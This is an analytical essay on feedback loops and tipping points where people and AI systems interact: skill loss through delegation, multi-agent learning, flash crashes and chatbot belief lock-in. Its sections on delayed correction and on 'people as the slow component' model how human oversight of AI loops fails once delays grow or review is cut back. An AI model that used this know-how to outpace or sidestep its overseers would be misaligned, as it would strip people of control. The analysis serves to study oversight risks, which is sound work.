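The result depends most on the assumption that the population is in equilibrium. At K = 2.016, the state in which nearly everyone says yes is as probable as the even split, and at higher K it is more probable. But without bias or pair influence, the even split remains stable against small disturbances at every K. A population that starts evenly split therefore reaches the other state only when random fluctuations carry it past the unstable state in between, at about 78% yes.

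Ma and colleagues show that this wait grows exponentially with the number of agents. At K = 2.016, their formula gives a wait of very roughly a hundred rounds of reconsideration for 100 agents, and about 10²¹ rounds for 1,000. A committee might therefore flip near the published threshold, but a country would not change unless something else pushed it. A population already saying yes would keep doing so until K fell to about 1.72. The model does contain hysteresis, but a large population would not jump in either direction at 2.016.

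Contucci and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out time, and that a medical team may have to decide long before its opinions settle. They also assume that everyone influences everyone, which they need to solve the equations. A widely used chatbot reaches millions of people at once, but most of those people discuss things with only a few others. If a population consists of groups that mostly talk among themselves, the groups might flip one at a time, and the total would then change in steps. Two-valued opinions suit a decision about surgery better than they suit beliefs, because a person can become slightly less sure of a belief without changing sides.

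The model uses no data. *The inverse problem beyond two-body interaction* (2022) gives a method for estimating K, J and h from observed opinions. In numerical tests, the method recovered them to within a few percent from 20,000 samples. The paper covers only one kind of agent and leaves populations of people and AI for later work. Until someone makes such estimates, the model supports only the claim that a jump is possible.

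### Losing a skill through reliance on AI

Reliance can also reinforce itself. People who delegate a task practise it less, and as they get worse at it they have more reason to delegate. Three papers from 2026 put versions of this idea into equations: *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han), *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues), and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues). All three report a threshold, but not all of their equations produce a jump.

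| Model | What changes over time | Reported threshold | Do the equations give a jump? | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment paradox | Skill and delegation | AI at about 85% of expert level | Yes, but at 100% | Rates of skill loss |
| Epistemic collapse | Human cognition, data quality, model capability | A critical level of reliance | No | None |
| Cognitive coevolution | Reasoning, knowledge, machine capability | 11.98 on the model's own scale | Yes, if AI harms learning enough | Test scores for AI, but none for its effect on people |

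#### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues describe people by their skill H and the share of tasks they delegate, D, both between 0 and 1. K is now the AI's capability as a fraction of an expert's, and the Greek letters are constant rates:

H′ = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D′ = D(1 − D)·[γ(K − H) + δD]

People build skill by practicing the tasks they don't delegate, but they build it slowly when they have little to begin with. Delegation erodes their skill. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. Because of the small number ε, someone with no skill can start building it again.

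The state with full skill and no delegation is stable while K is below 1. The state with no skill and full delegation is stable at any K above zero, because any AI outperforms a person with no skill. When K reaches 1, the first state becomes unstable and only the second remains, so skill collapses from full to none. Making the AI slightly worse again does not restore the skill, so the equations produce a jump with hysteresis.

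Park and colleagues got the figure of 0.85 by simulating 100 people with random variation for 200 steps, repeating each setting 50 times. Typical final skill was above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They placed the threshold where this curve was steepest. Their explanation is that random events push individuals into dependence before the skilled state has disappeared. That is plausible, but a steep curve of averages cannot show whether individuals jumped or declined gradually. If the explanation is right, a longer run would probably also give a lower threshold.

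Their claim of near-irreversibility is also too strong. They write that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, because the time needed to relearn from nothing is proportional to 1/ε. In their own test, however, reducing ε from 0.25 to 0.01 lengthened recovery from 28 time units to 78, which is less than threefold, not the 25-fold increase that proportionality would imply. In the first equation, skill grows slowly at first and then ever faster once people stop delegating, so the dependent state lasts because people keep delegating, not because they can no longer relearn.

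The data concern how fast skill decays. Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate β separately to four results, one each from education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation. They point out that a model with one adjustable number per observation will always fit. They also converted some of the results loosely, treating a 38% failure rate among pilots on tests of situational awareness as a 38% loss of skill. In a larger test, the model used three parameters and explained about 95% of the variation in 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in the OECD's PISA school tests.

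But for that fit, Park and colleagues used each country's internet adoption as the measure of delegation and fitted only the equation for skill. This opens the loop, so the result cannot support a threshold that the loop creates. Falling scores could also have other causes, such as changes in curriculum. Park and colleagues say the evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold. By their benchmark measure, GPT-4 had already passed 0.85 in March 2023, so the hypothesis can be tested now.

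If the model is right, some practice without AI helps but does not restore much skill. At K = 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people in the simulation still ended with less than a third of full skill.

#### Epistemic collapse

Wu and colleagues link human cognition, data quality and AI model capability. People supply the data, the data improve the models, and synthetic text degrades both the data and the models. The paper reports that once the degree to which people hand their thinking to AI passes a critical value, the healthy state loses its stability in a transcritical bifurcation, in which two steady states meet and exchange stability.

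The published equations do not support this. With u fixed, every equation is linear, and for each u above zero the system has exactly one resting point, which is always stable. There is no second point for it to meet. The equation for human cognition,

H′ = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

also contains neither Q nor M, so models never influence people except through the fixed u, and the loop back to them is open. If a and b are 1 and there is no outside help r_H, cognition settles at (1 − u)/u. That is 9 when u is 0.1, 4 at 0.2, 1 at 0.5 and 0.25 at 0.8. The decline is steepest at low reliance and flattens afterwards, which is the reverse of a cliff. It would also reverse if people relied less on AI.

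Wu and colleagues located their threshold where the slope of data quality changes most sharply as u rises. They present the model as a conceptual framework, without data. A jump might become possible if u rose as H fell, that is, if people relied more on AI as they became less able. Park and colleagues' equation for delegation includes this relationship.

#### Cognitive coevolution

Jolakoski and colleagues start from a model that psychologists use to study ageing. In this model, fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge) support each other. Without AI, they settle at about 88 and 105 on an IQ-like scale. AI can strengthen or weaken each form of support. Its influence grows with the ratio of machine capability to human capability, so any decline in human capability makes that influence stronger.

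If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge severely enough, this loop produces a fold. In the main example, AI at full influence would change that contribution from its normal value to minus half that value. The stable state then disappears when the part of machine capability that does not depend on people reaches 11.98, on a scale where zero corresponds to the benchmark scores of a leading model and about 48 to the level of a well-educated adult. If nothing else changes, a fold first appears when the maximum weakening is 1.23 times the normal contribution, so an AI influence that could at most cancel the contribution would not produce one.

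Past the fold, the model has no resting point with positive knowledge. The scores fall out of the range the equations can describe because nothing makes the decline level off, so the model shows the system leaving one state but not reaching another. The collapse would also be slow by everyday standards, since Jolakoski and colleagues chose parameters that make the human-only system take 20 to 60 years to settle. A jump is sudden only relative to the small change in conditions that sets it off.

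Under other assumptions, both forms of intelligence rise. This happens if the percentage by which AI increases reasoning's contribution to knowledge is more than about 1.9 times the percentage by which it speeds the decay of reasoning. If AI instead makes knowledge suppress reasoning, the two can oscillate. The oscillation grows gradually from zero as conditions pass the threshold, so the transition is continuous. In the example, a cycle lasts 31.5 years and takes fluid intelligence as low as 9, far too low to describe any working population. Jolakoski and colleagues varied the effects of AI on people without fitting them to data, and present these outcomes as possibilities.

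Jolakoski and colleagues describe a trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved results in mathematics practice by about 48%. On a later exam without AI, the same students scored 17% below a control group. Students whose GPT-4 tutor had guardrails showed no significant deficit. Park and colleagues used the 17% to set a forgetting rate, but because it comes from a comparison with other students, it may mean that the first group learned less, not that they forgot what they knew. A single exam also cannot show whether a deficit lasts. To find hysteresis, researchers would have to withdraw the AI and follow the same people for months.

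### Learning agents that explore

Jumps can also arise when AI agents learn from one another's behaviour. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied agents that usually choose the action with the best reward but sometimes try others. How often they try others depends on the exploration rate, δ. At equilibrium, each agent chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(reward/δ), so agents almost always take the best action when δ is close to zero and choose at random when it is very large.

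In the game Stag Hunt, two hunters who pursue a stag together get 3 each. A hunter who pursues a stag alone gets 0, while the partner who hunts a hare gets 2. If both hunt hares, they get 1.5 each. When exploration is low, both hunting stag and both hunting hares are stable outcomes, because neither hunter gains by switching alone.

Suppose the agents cooperate on the stag and then both explore more. Each now finds the other less reliable, which makes the hare more attractive and both agents less reliable still. For these payoffs, the cooperative equilibrium disappears at a δ of about 0.36. Past that point, the agents go from choosing the stag about 82% of the time to choosing it about 2% of the time, at the only equilibrium left. When they stop exploring, they settle on hares, so a temporary rise in exploration has permanently halved their payoff. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that enough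 exploration by just one of the agents can have this effect.

The same mechanism can also help agents. When the outcome that is safer to aim for is also the better one, a burst of exploration moves agents out of the worse one. Depending on the game, exploration can multiply or divide the agents' payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor. When the agents want different outcomes, as in the game Battle of the Sexes, whether the change reverses depends on how much each agent explores and when, so the final exploration rate is not enough to predict the result.

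These results concern simple learners in small games, and the strongest proofs cover two agents with two actions each. The results do not measure how large language models behave in groups, but they do show that a routine technical setting can trigger a jump. Adding agents to a group could do the same, as could updating a widely used model that connects many applications. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the threshold.

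Hysteresis can also help make a deliberate change last. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) considers a population stuck with a wasteful technology because nobody gains by switching first. A planner raises a control parameter until the wasteful equilibrium disappears, waits for the population to switch, and then lowers the parameter to zero. The population keeps using the efficient technology.

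## Loops that run faster than people can respond

Delay slows a feedback loop that amplifies a disturbance, which gives people more time to act. In a loop that corrects a disturbance, however, a long enough delay causes the correction to create new swings. Wiener's 1960 warning about controllers that work on different time scales was about late correction.

### Late correction

Suppose an overseer measures how far an AI system has drifted from its intended behaviour and corrects it in proportion to the drift, x. If her information is always τ days old, the drift changes at the rate

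x′(t) = −k·x(t − τ)

where k is the strength of her correction. At a strength of 0.5 per day, she would halve the drift in 1.4 days if she could see it immediately. With a delay, the loop settles only while kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57, so her information can be at most about 3.1 days old.

At the threshold, the drift swings back and forth in a steady wave, and the delay is exactly a quarter of the wave's period. The overseer pushes hardest as the drift passes through zero, because she is responding to the peak a quarter of a wave earlier. Her push carries the drift past zero to the other side. For a wave of this period, feedback that should be negative acts as positive feedback with a loop gain of 2kτ/π, which again equals one at the threshold.

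What happens after a disturbance, at a correction strength of 0.5 per day:

| Delay | Behaviour | Size of each cycle compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 days | Returns without overshooting | no cycles |
| 2 days | Swings every 9 days | 22% |
| 3 days | Swings every 12 days | 88% |
| 4 days | Swings every 15 days | 191% |

An overseer whose corrections arrive four days late makes the drift worse, since in this model it would have stayed constant if she had left it alone. She could make the loop stable by halving the strength of her corrections, which brings kτ down to 1, but she would then remove drift more slowly.

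In a growth loop the sign is reversed, so x′(t) = k·x(t − τ). Delay slows the growth but never stops it, however long the delay is. At a strength of k = 0.5 per day, x doubles every 1.4 days without delay, every 2.4 days with a two-day delay and every 5.2 days with a ten-day delay.

Most worries about AI combine the two, with a disturbance that grows by itself while people correct it late:

x′(t) = g·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

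The correction strength k must exceed the growth rate g, and the delay must be shorter than 1/g, which is 1.44 times the disturbance's doubling time. If a problem doubles every day, an overseer who learns of it two days late cannot stabilize it by correcting in proportion to what she sees, however strong her correction is. A stronger correction also requires a shorter delay. When her correction is twice as strong as the growth, her information must be less than 0.87 doubling times old.

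This limit does not apply to an overseer who switches the system off, or to one who can forecast the growth accurately and correct for where the problem will be by the time she acts. But it shows why a loop's speed matters separately from its strength. If a growth loop becomes ten times faster and the overseer does not, a delay that was once manageable can become too long for her corrections to work.

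### How a few slow neutrons control a reactor

People control the growth loop in a nuclear reactor by hand or with ordinary machinery, although most of the loop runs far too fast for either. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The loop gain is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. Operators keep it at one for steady power and slightly above one to raise power.

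More than 99% of the neutrons are prompt, meaning they emerge almost at the moment of fission. The rest are delayed because they come from fission products that decay seconds or minutes later. *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary*, from a US Department of Energy training handbook, puts the average time from one generation to the next at about 0.00005 seconds for prompt neutrons and 12.5 seconds for delayed ones. The delayed share depends on the fuel, as DOE's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* explains, and is about 0.65% for uranium-235. That small share raises the average generation time to about 0.08 seconds, some 1,600 times longer than with prompt neutrons alone.

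With prompt neutrons alone, a gain of 1.001 would double a reactor's power every 0.035 seconds. With the delayed neutrons, the same gain doubles it in about 48 seconds, because the prompt neutrons by themselves fall slightly short of sustaining the reaction, and the power can't grow until the delayed neutrons make up the difference.

This protection ends when the excess gain reaches the delayed share. The prompt neutrons can then sustain the reaction alone, a condition called prompt criticality. The standard equations, simplified by treating all delayed neutrons as one group, give these doubling times:

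| Excess of the gain over one | Time for power to double |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48 seconds |
| 0.3% | 10 seconds |
| 0.5% | 2.6 seconds |
| 0.6% | 0.8 seconds |
| 0.7% | 0.06 seconds |
| 0.8% | 0.02 seconds |

In a nuclear reactor, the neutron level grows about twelve times faster when each generation of neutrons is 0.7% larger than the last instead of 0.6%. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, gives an example with a 1.2% excess and no delayed neutrons, the small fraction released some time after fission. In that example, the neutron level rises sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and almost 500 million-fold in a tenth of a second.

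Prompt criticality is a threshold without hysteresis. When the excess passes 0.65%, the growth rate of the reactor's power climbs very steeply, but the power itself does not jump to a new value. Lowering the gain brings back slow growth if the reactor is still intact.

Operators of some research reactors cross the threshold on purpose to produce short pulses of power. The IAEA mentions the TRIGA type, whose fuel is specially designed for this. The fuel becomes less reactive as it heats up, which ends the pulse long before a person could react. In that reactor, a correcting loop about as fast as the growth loop keeps the power under control, as a slow component does in other reactors.

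#### People as the slow component

People may slow an AI loop in a similar way. Suppose a company lets AI agents change its software, and each change prompts an average of 1.05 more. Of these, an average of 0.9 pass automated checks within a minute, and the other 0.15 wait a day for a person to review them. The automated route can't sustain growth alone because it produces fewer than one new change per change, so the number of changes doubles only about every 1.7 days. The company then relaxes its rules so that 1.01 pass automatically and 0.04 go to a person. Each change still prompts 1.05 more on average, and people still review some of them, but the number now doubles about every 70 minutes.

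These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the critical point can come well before people leave the loop. It comes when the part that runs without them reaches a gain of one. An audit that checked only whether people still took part would find that they did, both before and after the critical point.

The comparison works only where fast and slow routes run in parallel, as prompt and delayed neutrons do. If a person must approve every step, every step has to wait for that person, and automating the other work has a limited effect. For example, if a cycle takes ten days of machine work and one day of review, making the machine work a hundred times faster shortens the cycle from 11 days to 1.1. Review then takes up most of the remaining time, so it becomes the obvious thing to cut next.

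The most important difference between a reactor and an AI loop is that companies choose how much of the loop waits for people. They can change that share from one week to the next, and they are tempted to reduce it because the loop then runs faster. In a reactor, the share of delayed neutrons is fixed for a given fuel, and engineers know it to within a few percent. Nobody has published a measurement of the gain that a commercial AI loop would have without its human steps, so nobody knows how close any of these loops is to the equivalent of prompt criticality.

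People have another advantage over delayed neutrons, which only slow the chain reaction. A reviewer can also lower the loop's gain by refusing, but one who approves everything only adds delay.

### When pilots and aircraft oscillate together

Aviation has the longest record of what happens when a person corrects a fast machine slightly too late. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's attempts to steady the aircraft make it swing, and further attempts sustain or enlarge the swing. Pilots have had this problem since the Wright brothers. Engineers often call it aircraft-pilot coupling instead, because the pilot and aircraft produce the oscillation together and "pilot-induced" suggests that the pilot made a mistake.

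The American engineer Duane McRuer developed the standard description of the human half of this loop in the 1960s. He found that people adapt to the machine they are controlling, responding differently to a sluggish aircraft than to a nimble one, so that person and machine together behave much the same in each case. Around the frequency that matters most for stability, the combination corrects an error at a rate proportional to its size, after a short delay. McRuer's crossover model is therefore the overseer's equation with k in corrections per second and τ usually between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. It is named after the crossover frequency, which equals k and is the frequency at which the gain round the loop is one.

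At a delay of 0.3 seconds, the pilot has to keep the gain k below about 5.2 per second. The pilot also needs more than a certain minimum gain to have significant control over the aircraft's quick pitching motion, according to a National Academies analysis of severe cases. Demanding tasks such as landing, refuelling in the air and tracking a target push the pilot towards the upper limit because they require tight, rapid correction. According to *Investigating the PIO-Susceptibility of the F-4C*, oscillations usually begin during such tasks, when pilot and aircraft together are already operating near the edge of stability.

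#### How a speed limit adds delay

In modern aircraft, a further delay often appears without warning. The pilot's commands go to an actuator, a hydraulic cylinder or motor that moves a control surface such as an elevator. Every actuator has a maximum speed, which has no effect until the commands require faster movement. The surface then falls behind and is still moving one way after the pilot has reversed the command.

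Suppose a control surface can move at 20° a second and the pilot swings the command back and forth every 1.6 seconds. The surface can follow a swing of 5° each way. At 10° it trails the command by about 0.17 seconds, and at 20° by about 0.29 seconds, which is as long as the pilot's delay. The lag therefore appears when the pilot is making the largest corrections, and it grows with them.

Adding such a limit to the crossover model shows why the onset is sudden. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a correction strength of 4 per second, kτ is 1.2 and a small wobble dies away. But if each degree of surface movement turns the aircraft by one degree a second, and the surface can move no faster than 20° a second, swings of the surface beyond roughly 18° each way grow. Very large swings die away only if kτ is below 1, while the limit for small ones is 1.57. If a pilot's kτ is between these values, the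 loop damps small disturbances and amplifies large ones. A big enough shock then moves the system from one pattern to the other while the conditions stay the same, as with the office's two stable states.

This also explains why tests can miss the danger. The X-15, a rocket plane of around 1960, passes criteria that assume a linear system, although its pilots experienced the oscillation. Any test that keeps the controls within their speed limit involves a different loop from the one that forms in an emergency.

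#### The accidents

The Space Shuttle's landing tests in 1977 followed this pattern. The first four landings went smoothly. On the fifth, with reporters and spectators watching, the pilot saw that he was going to overshoot his touchdown point and tried to force the orbiter down. It began to oscillate seven seconds before it touched the runway, then bounced several times. The control surfaces on its wings were moving as fast as they could throughout.

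Systems Technology's *Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, a history by the engineering company McRuer helped found, describes a cluster of severe cases in the early 1990s in which actuators reached their speed limits. Two ended in crashes. In April 1992 the prototype YF-22, forerunner of the F-22 fighter, was making a low pass at Edwards Air Force Base when its nose began pitching up and down. Seconds later it hit the runway and slid on its belly. In August 1993 a Swedish JAS 39 Gripen went out of control during a display over Stockholm. The pilot had demanded rapid pitch and roll together, which overloaded the surfaces that controlled both. He ejected, and the aircraft fell in the middle of the city without killing anyone. Another Gripen had crashed on landing in 1989, also after oscillating in pitch.

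A pilot can often end such an oscillation by letting go of the stick, which opens the loop. Close to the ground, however, the pilot rarely has time to recognise the problem, and letting go conflicts with the effort to keep control of the aircraft.

The number of cases a team can handle would limit its oversight of AI much as an actuator's top speed limits a control system. The team's delay is roughly constant below that number, but above it cases queue, and corrections fall further behind as the problem grows. A prompt response to minor incidents therefore doesn't show that a team could respond promptly to a major one. Nobody has tested whether such teams overshoot as pilots do. Teams also have an advantage over pilots, because many AI systems can be paused and an aircraft in flight cannot.

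### Trading in less than a second

Financial markets are the best-documented case of machines reacting to one another faster than people can follow. The strongest claim about them comes from *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson et al., 2013), which examined 18,520 very fast price movements in US shares between 2006 and 2011. The data came from the market-data company Nanex, which counts a movement only if a share's price moves in one direction at least ten times without reversing, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012, *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*).

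Johnson and colleagues concluded that at time scales below about one second, trading passes abruptly from a mixed phase of people and machines to an all-machine phase in which extreme price movements are frequent. They argue that an algorithm that must act within milliseconds can process little information and has few strategies to choose from, so many algorithms make the same move together. The ten companies whose shares were most susceptible to these movements were large international banks, so the researchers suggested a hidden link between the movements and the slower breakdown of the financial system after 2006.

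"Abrupt" here describes a transition between slower and faster events, not a change in the market on a particular date. Even if the transition is real, it is not an example of a loop whose behavior changed abruptly after someone closed it. The criteria also exclude events longer than 1.5 seconds, so the sample contains few events slow enough for people to respond to.

#### Other explanations for the fast crashes

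Three other analyses of similar events found causes that do not need algorithms to react to one another.

| Analysis | Events | Period | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 18,520 | 2006–2011 | Crowds of algorithms |
| Golub and colleagues | 5,140 | Four volatile months of 2008 and 2010 | Market rules |
| Braun and colleagues | 5,529 | 2007–2008 | Single large orders |
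| Henrichs and colleagues | 1,987 | 2014 and 2021 | Brief shortages of standing orders |

Golub and colleagues blamed a type of order that US rules allow. Ordinarily an exchange has to pass an order on if another exchange displays a better price. A trader can avoid this by marking the order as an intermarket sweep and sending matching orders to the other exchanges. But the rule protects only the best price on each exchange. Once the offers at those prices are gone, the rest of the order can trade at worse and worse prices on one exchange while the others still have better ones. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and then returned to their previous level. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 carried the sweep mark.

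About 68% of the events in the sample started this way. The average event lasted 413 milliseconds and moved the price by 2.45%. The finding shows how prices fell, but not what prompted the orders. An algorithm can send a sweep order in response to another algorithm, so the market rule and feedback could both help explain the same event.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues tested the feedback explanation more directly in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017). If algorithms drive one another, the price should move in many small steps, whereas one very large order should cause most of the movement in a single step, even if the exchange records many trades as the order uses up successive standing offers. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the upward spikes, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. In more than 40% of events, a single order, which a person could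 have placed as easily as a machine, was enough to produce the full 0.8% move.

Shares prone to these events tended to have few standing orders. In 2008 Goldman Sachs had 124 events, while Apple, whose list of orders was densely filled, had nine. Braun and colleagues concluded that their results do not support Johnson's. However, they could time trades only to the nearest second and had to space the trades within each second evenly. Their result also does not cover the around 40% of events in which no single order dominated.

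The most recent test, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), removes the timing problem by using records accurate to a millisecond for 2014 and a nanosecond for 2021. It covered 100 heavily traded shares in each year and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 492 (just over a third) happened on 28 January, the most turbulent day, and 444 of those were in American Airlines shares. That week, crowds of small investors drove up the prices of shares that professional funds had bet against, so people had a large part in that day's ultrafast events.

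The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the events, and the largest price steps came with small trading volumes. Most events occurred just after the market opened or closed, when traders cancel many standing orders. Henrichs and colleagues infer that these cancellations leave gaps between the prices of the remaining orders, and that the price jumps across a gap when the next order arrives. The pattern looked similar in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, although algorithms had taken over nearly all trading in between, so interactions among algorithms did not appear to be responsible.

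This is good evidence against the idea that crowds of algorithms cause most of these events, but it does not rule out feedback. Henrichs and colleagues did not have the full record of orders, so they could not see who cancelled them or why, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms may be at work. Algorithms that withdraw their orders because others have withdrawn theirs would also leave fewer orders on the list before a crash.

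Nobody can intervene in one of these events, whatever starts it. Prices often recover as quickly as they moved. In about a quarter of the events that Braun and colleagues studied, the price had almost fully recovered after a single trade. In around 30%, it had reversed less than a fifth of the movement after a hundred trades.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash lasted minutes rather than milliseconds and affected the whole US stock market. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, most of it in less than five minutes, and regained most of the loss within the next fifteen. Staff of the two responsible regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their final account to 30 September 2010, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko,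 Kyle and colleagues, reproduces the account's main passages.

Investors were already nervous that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish.

That rule created a feedback loop, because the algorithm's sales added to the volume and higher volume made the algorithm sell faster. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume again. The loop would have amplified itself once each contract the algorithm sold led to about eleven contracts of trading in the next minute, since 9% of eleven is roughly one. The regulators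 did not report how much trading each sale led to, so it is unclear whether the loop crossed that threshold or only added to selling that was already heavy.

By 2:45 p.m. the algorithm had sold 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes. Standing orders to buy had dropped to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of that morning's level. With so few buy orders left, even a modest sale would lower the price sharply. That could trigger stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a chosen level and so push it down further.

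At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. An automatic rule paused the market whenever a chain of stop-loss orders was about to move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction to find a starting price. Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed and began to recover shortly afterwards. By 3:08 p.m. they were nearly back to their level before the fall.

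Five seconds is too short for most people, let alone a committee, to work out what is going on. If the pause helped, it did so by interrupting the loop long enough for buy orders to collect. A machine triggered it under a rule set beforehand, so the exchange didn't have to wait for a person, who would have responded too late. The timing is strong evidence that the pause mattered, but this was one event with no comparison, and the selling might have stopped at about the same moment anyway.

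The pause did not cover the shares themselves, and trading in them stayed disorderly because sell orders triggered by the fall met almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. The exchanges later cancelled some of them.

#### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues used the records of every account that traded the E-mini that day and on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour as prices collapsed. Second by second, the contracts these traders held had the same relation to price changes as on the earlier days. The slower firms classed as market makers did change their behaviour.

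These intermediaries ran out of capacity. Together they never held more than about 6,000 contracts net, and the fund was selling 75,000. Once they were full, they would take on more only at much lower prices. The market therefore went from absorbing sales to amplifying them, while its fastest participants followed the same rules as before. A regulator who had tested each of their programs on an ordinary day would have learned how it would behave on 6 May, but would still not have foreseen the crash. In *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a review that also covers social media and online collaboration, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues similarly conclude that the collective outcome cannot be deduced from the behaviour of either the people or the machines alone.

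Nanex disputed the regulators' account, arguing that the fund's algorithm had mostly waited for buyers, so it hardly pushed the price down, and that it made most of its sales after the market had reached its lowest point. Nanex blamed the crash on a flood of price quotes that it said delayed the exchanges' data feeds, so traders were reacting to old prices. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later analysis that disputes part of Nanex's account, finding that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which execute at once at whatever price is available. If Nanex was right about the data feeds, delay helped cause the crash as well as preventing people from correcting it.

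The price of the E-mini returned to its old level within about 23 minutes, so it showed no hysteresis. The crash was a change of regime lasting several minutes, during which a market that normally damps disturbances amplified one.

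## Feedback between chatbots and their users' beliefs

When a chatbot learns from its users and they learn from it, each side can treat its own earlier claims as independent evidence. Suppose many people half believe that a supplement cures headaches. A company trains a model on their messages, and the model repeats the belief to them. They take it for the view of a well-read outsider and become surer, even though nobody has learned anything new about headaches. They then write with more confidence, and the next version of the model learns from what they write.

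### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this double counting with a model that has an exact threshold. One AI and N − 1 users estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every user takes a measurement with random error and combines all her measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines the latest estimates of all the users. Each party weights an estimate by its precision, the reciprocal of its variance, so estimates held with more confidence count for more. The AI counts only a fraction λ₁ of the precision each user reports, and each user counts only a fraction λ₂ of the precision the AI reports.

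Users mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although it already contains what they told the AI earlier. When the AI returns their evidence, they count it again and send the result back. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by the loop gain, (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. (The spectral radius here is the square root of the gain, because a trip takes two steps, so both pass one at the same point.) Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges to the true value if the gain is one or less. Above one, the estimates settle on a wrong value while the users' confidence keeps growing.

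With 100 users and both trust values at 0.09, the gain is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.81. A user's confidence then settles at 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 times what her own measurements justify. Even so, her typical error in the long run is about half as large as she thinks, because she has also benefited from 99 other people's measurements. With both trust values at 0.11, the gain is 1.21. The weight of old evidence then doubles in less than four trips, while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so early measurements soon outweigh all later ones.

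The model's equations also give the size of the users' final error. At a gain of 1.21, their final estimate is about as accurate as if they had pooled their first 21 rounds of measurements (2,100 in all) and then stopped. The typical error is about 2% of the error in a single measurement. At a gain of 1.01, the equivalent stopping point is 400 rounds. The lasting error therefore grows gradually from zero as the gain passes one, with no jump where the regime changes. "False" in the theorem means only that the users never get the number exactly right. Lock-in would do more damage if they began with a shared mistake, such as a rumour, because they would keep it after better evidence had arrived.

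Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in these equations it lasts only while trust stays high. If both trust values fell back to 0.09, old evidence would lose 19% of its weight on each trip. After 50 trips at the higher gain, users would need about 45 trips at the lower gain to shed the excess, and would then learn the truth. Hysteresis would require trust to depend on belief, for example by rising as people grew surer of what the AI told them.

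If the AI adds up its users' evidence, doubling the number of users doubles the gain, so a chatbot with millions of users would cross the threshold at tiny levels of trust. If it averaged their opinions instead, λ₁ would shrink as the number of users grew, the gain would equal λ₂, and the system would cross the threshold only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues point out that people discount large groups, and that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. They also acknowledge that fact-checking, and whatever an AI learns from sources other than its users, would work against lock-in.

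They then replaced the numbers with opinions in plain language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played 100 people and the authority they consulted, on four topics from a Reddit debate forum. After 200 rounds, the simulated people had gathered near one end of the scale on every topic. They received no new evidence during the runs, so the simulation cannot show that locked-in agents would have resisted it. Because the same model played every part, their agreement may partly reflect its own tendencies.

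### A test on a year of real chats

If chatbots narrow their users' ideas through repeated training, the narrowing should speed up whenever a company switches to a model trained on newer human data. Qiu and colleagues looked for this in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a website over a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. By their main measure, users' messages are diverse if two concepts picked at random usually share only a broad category. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

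The data covered three model switches, two for GPT-3.5 Turbo and one for GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design, which checks whether the slope of a trend changes at a given date. The method would detect a kink if diversity had been falling by 1% a month and began falling by 2% a month, but not if it fell by 5% overnight and then continued falling by 1% a month. Qiu and colleagues describe "sudden but sustained drops in diversity" in their abstract, but the test can support only the claim that diversity declined faster after each switch.

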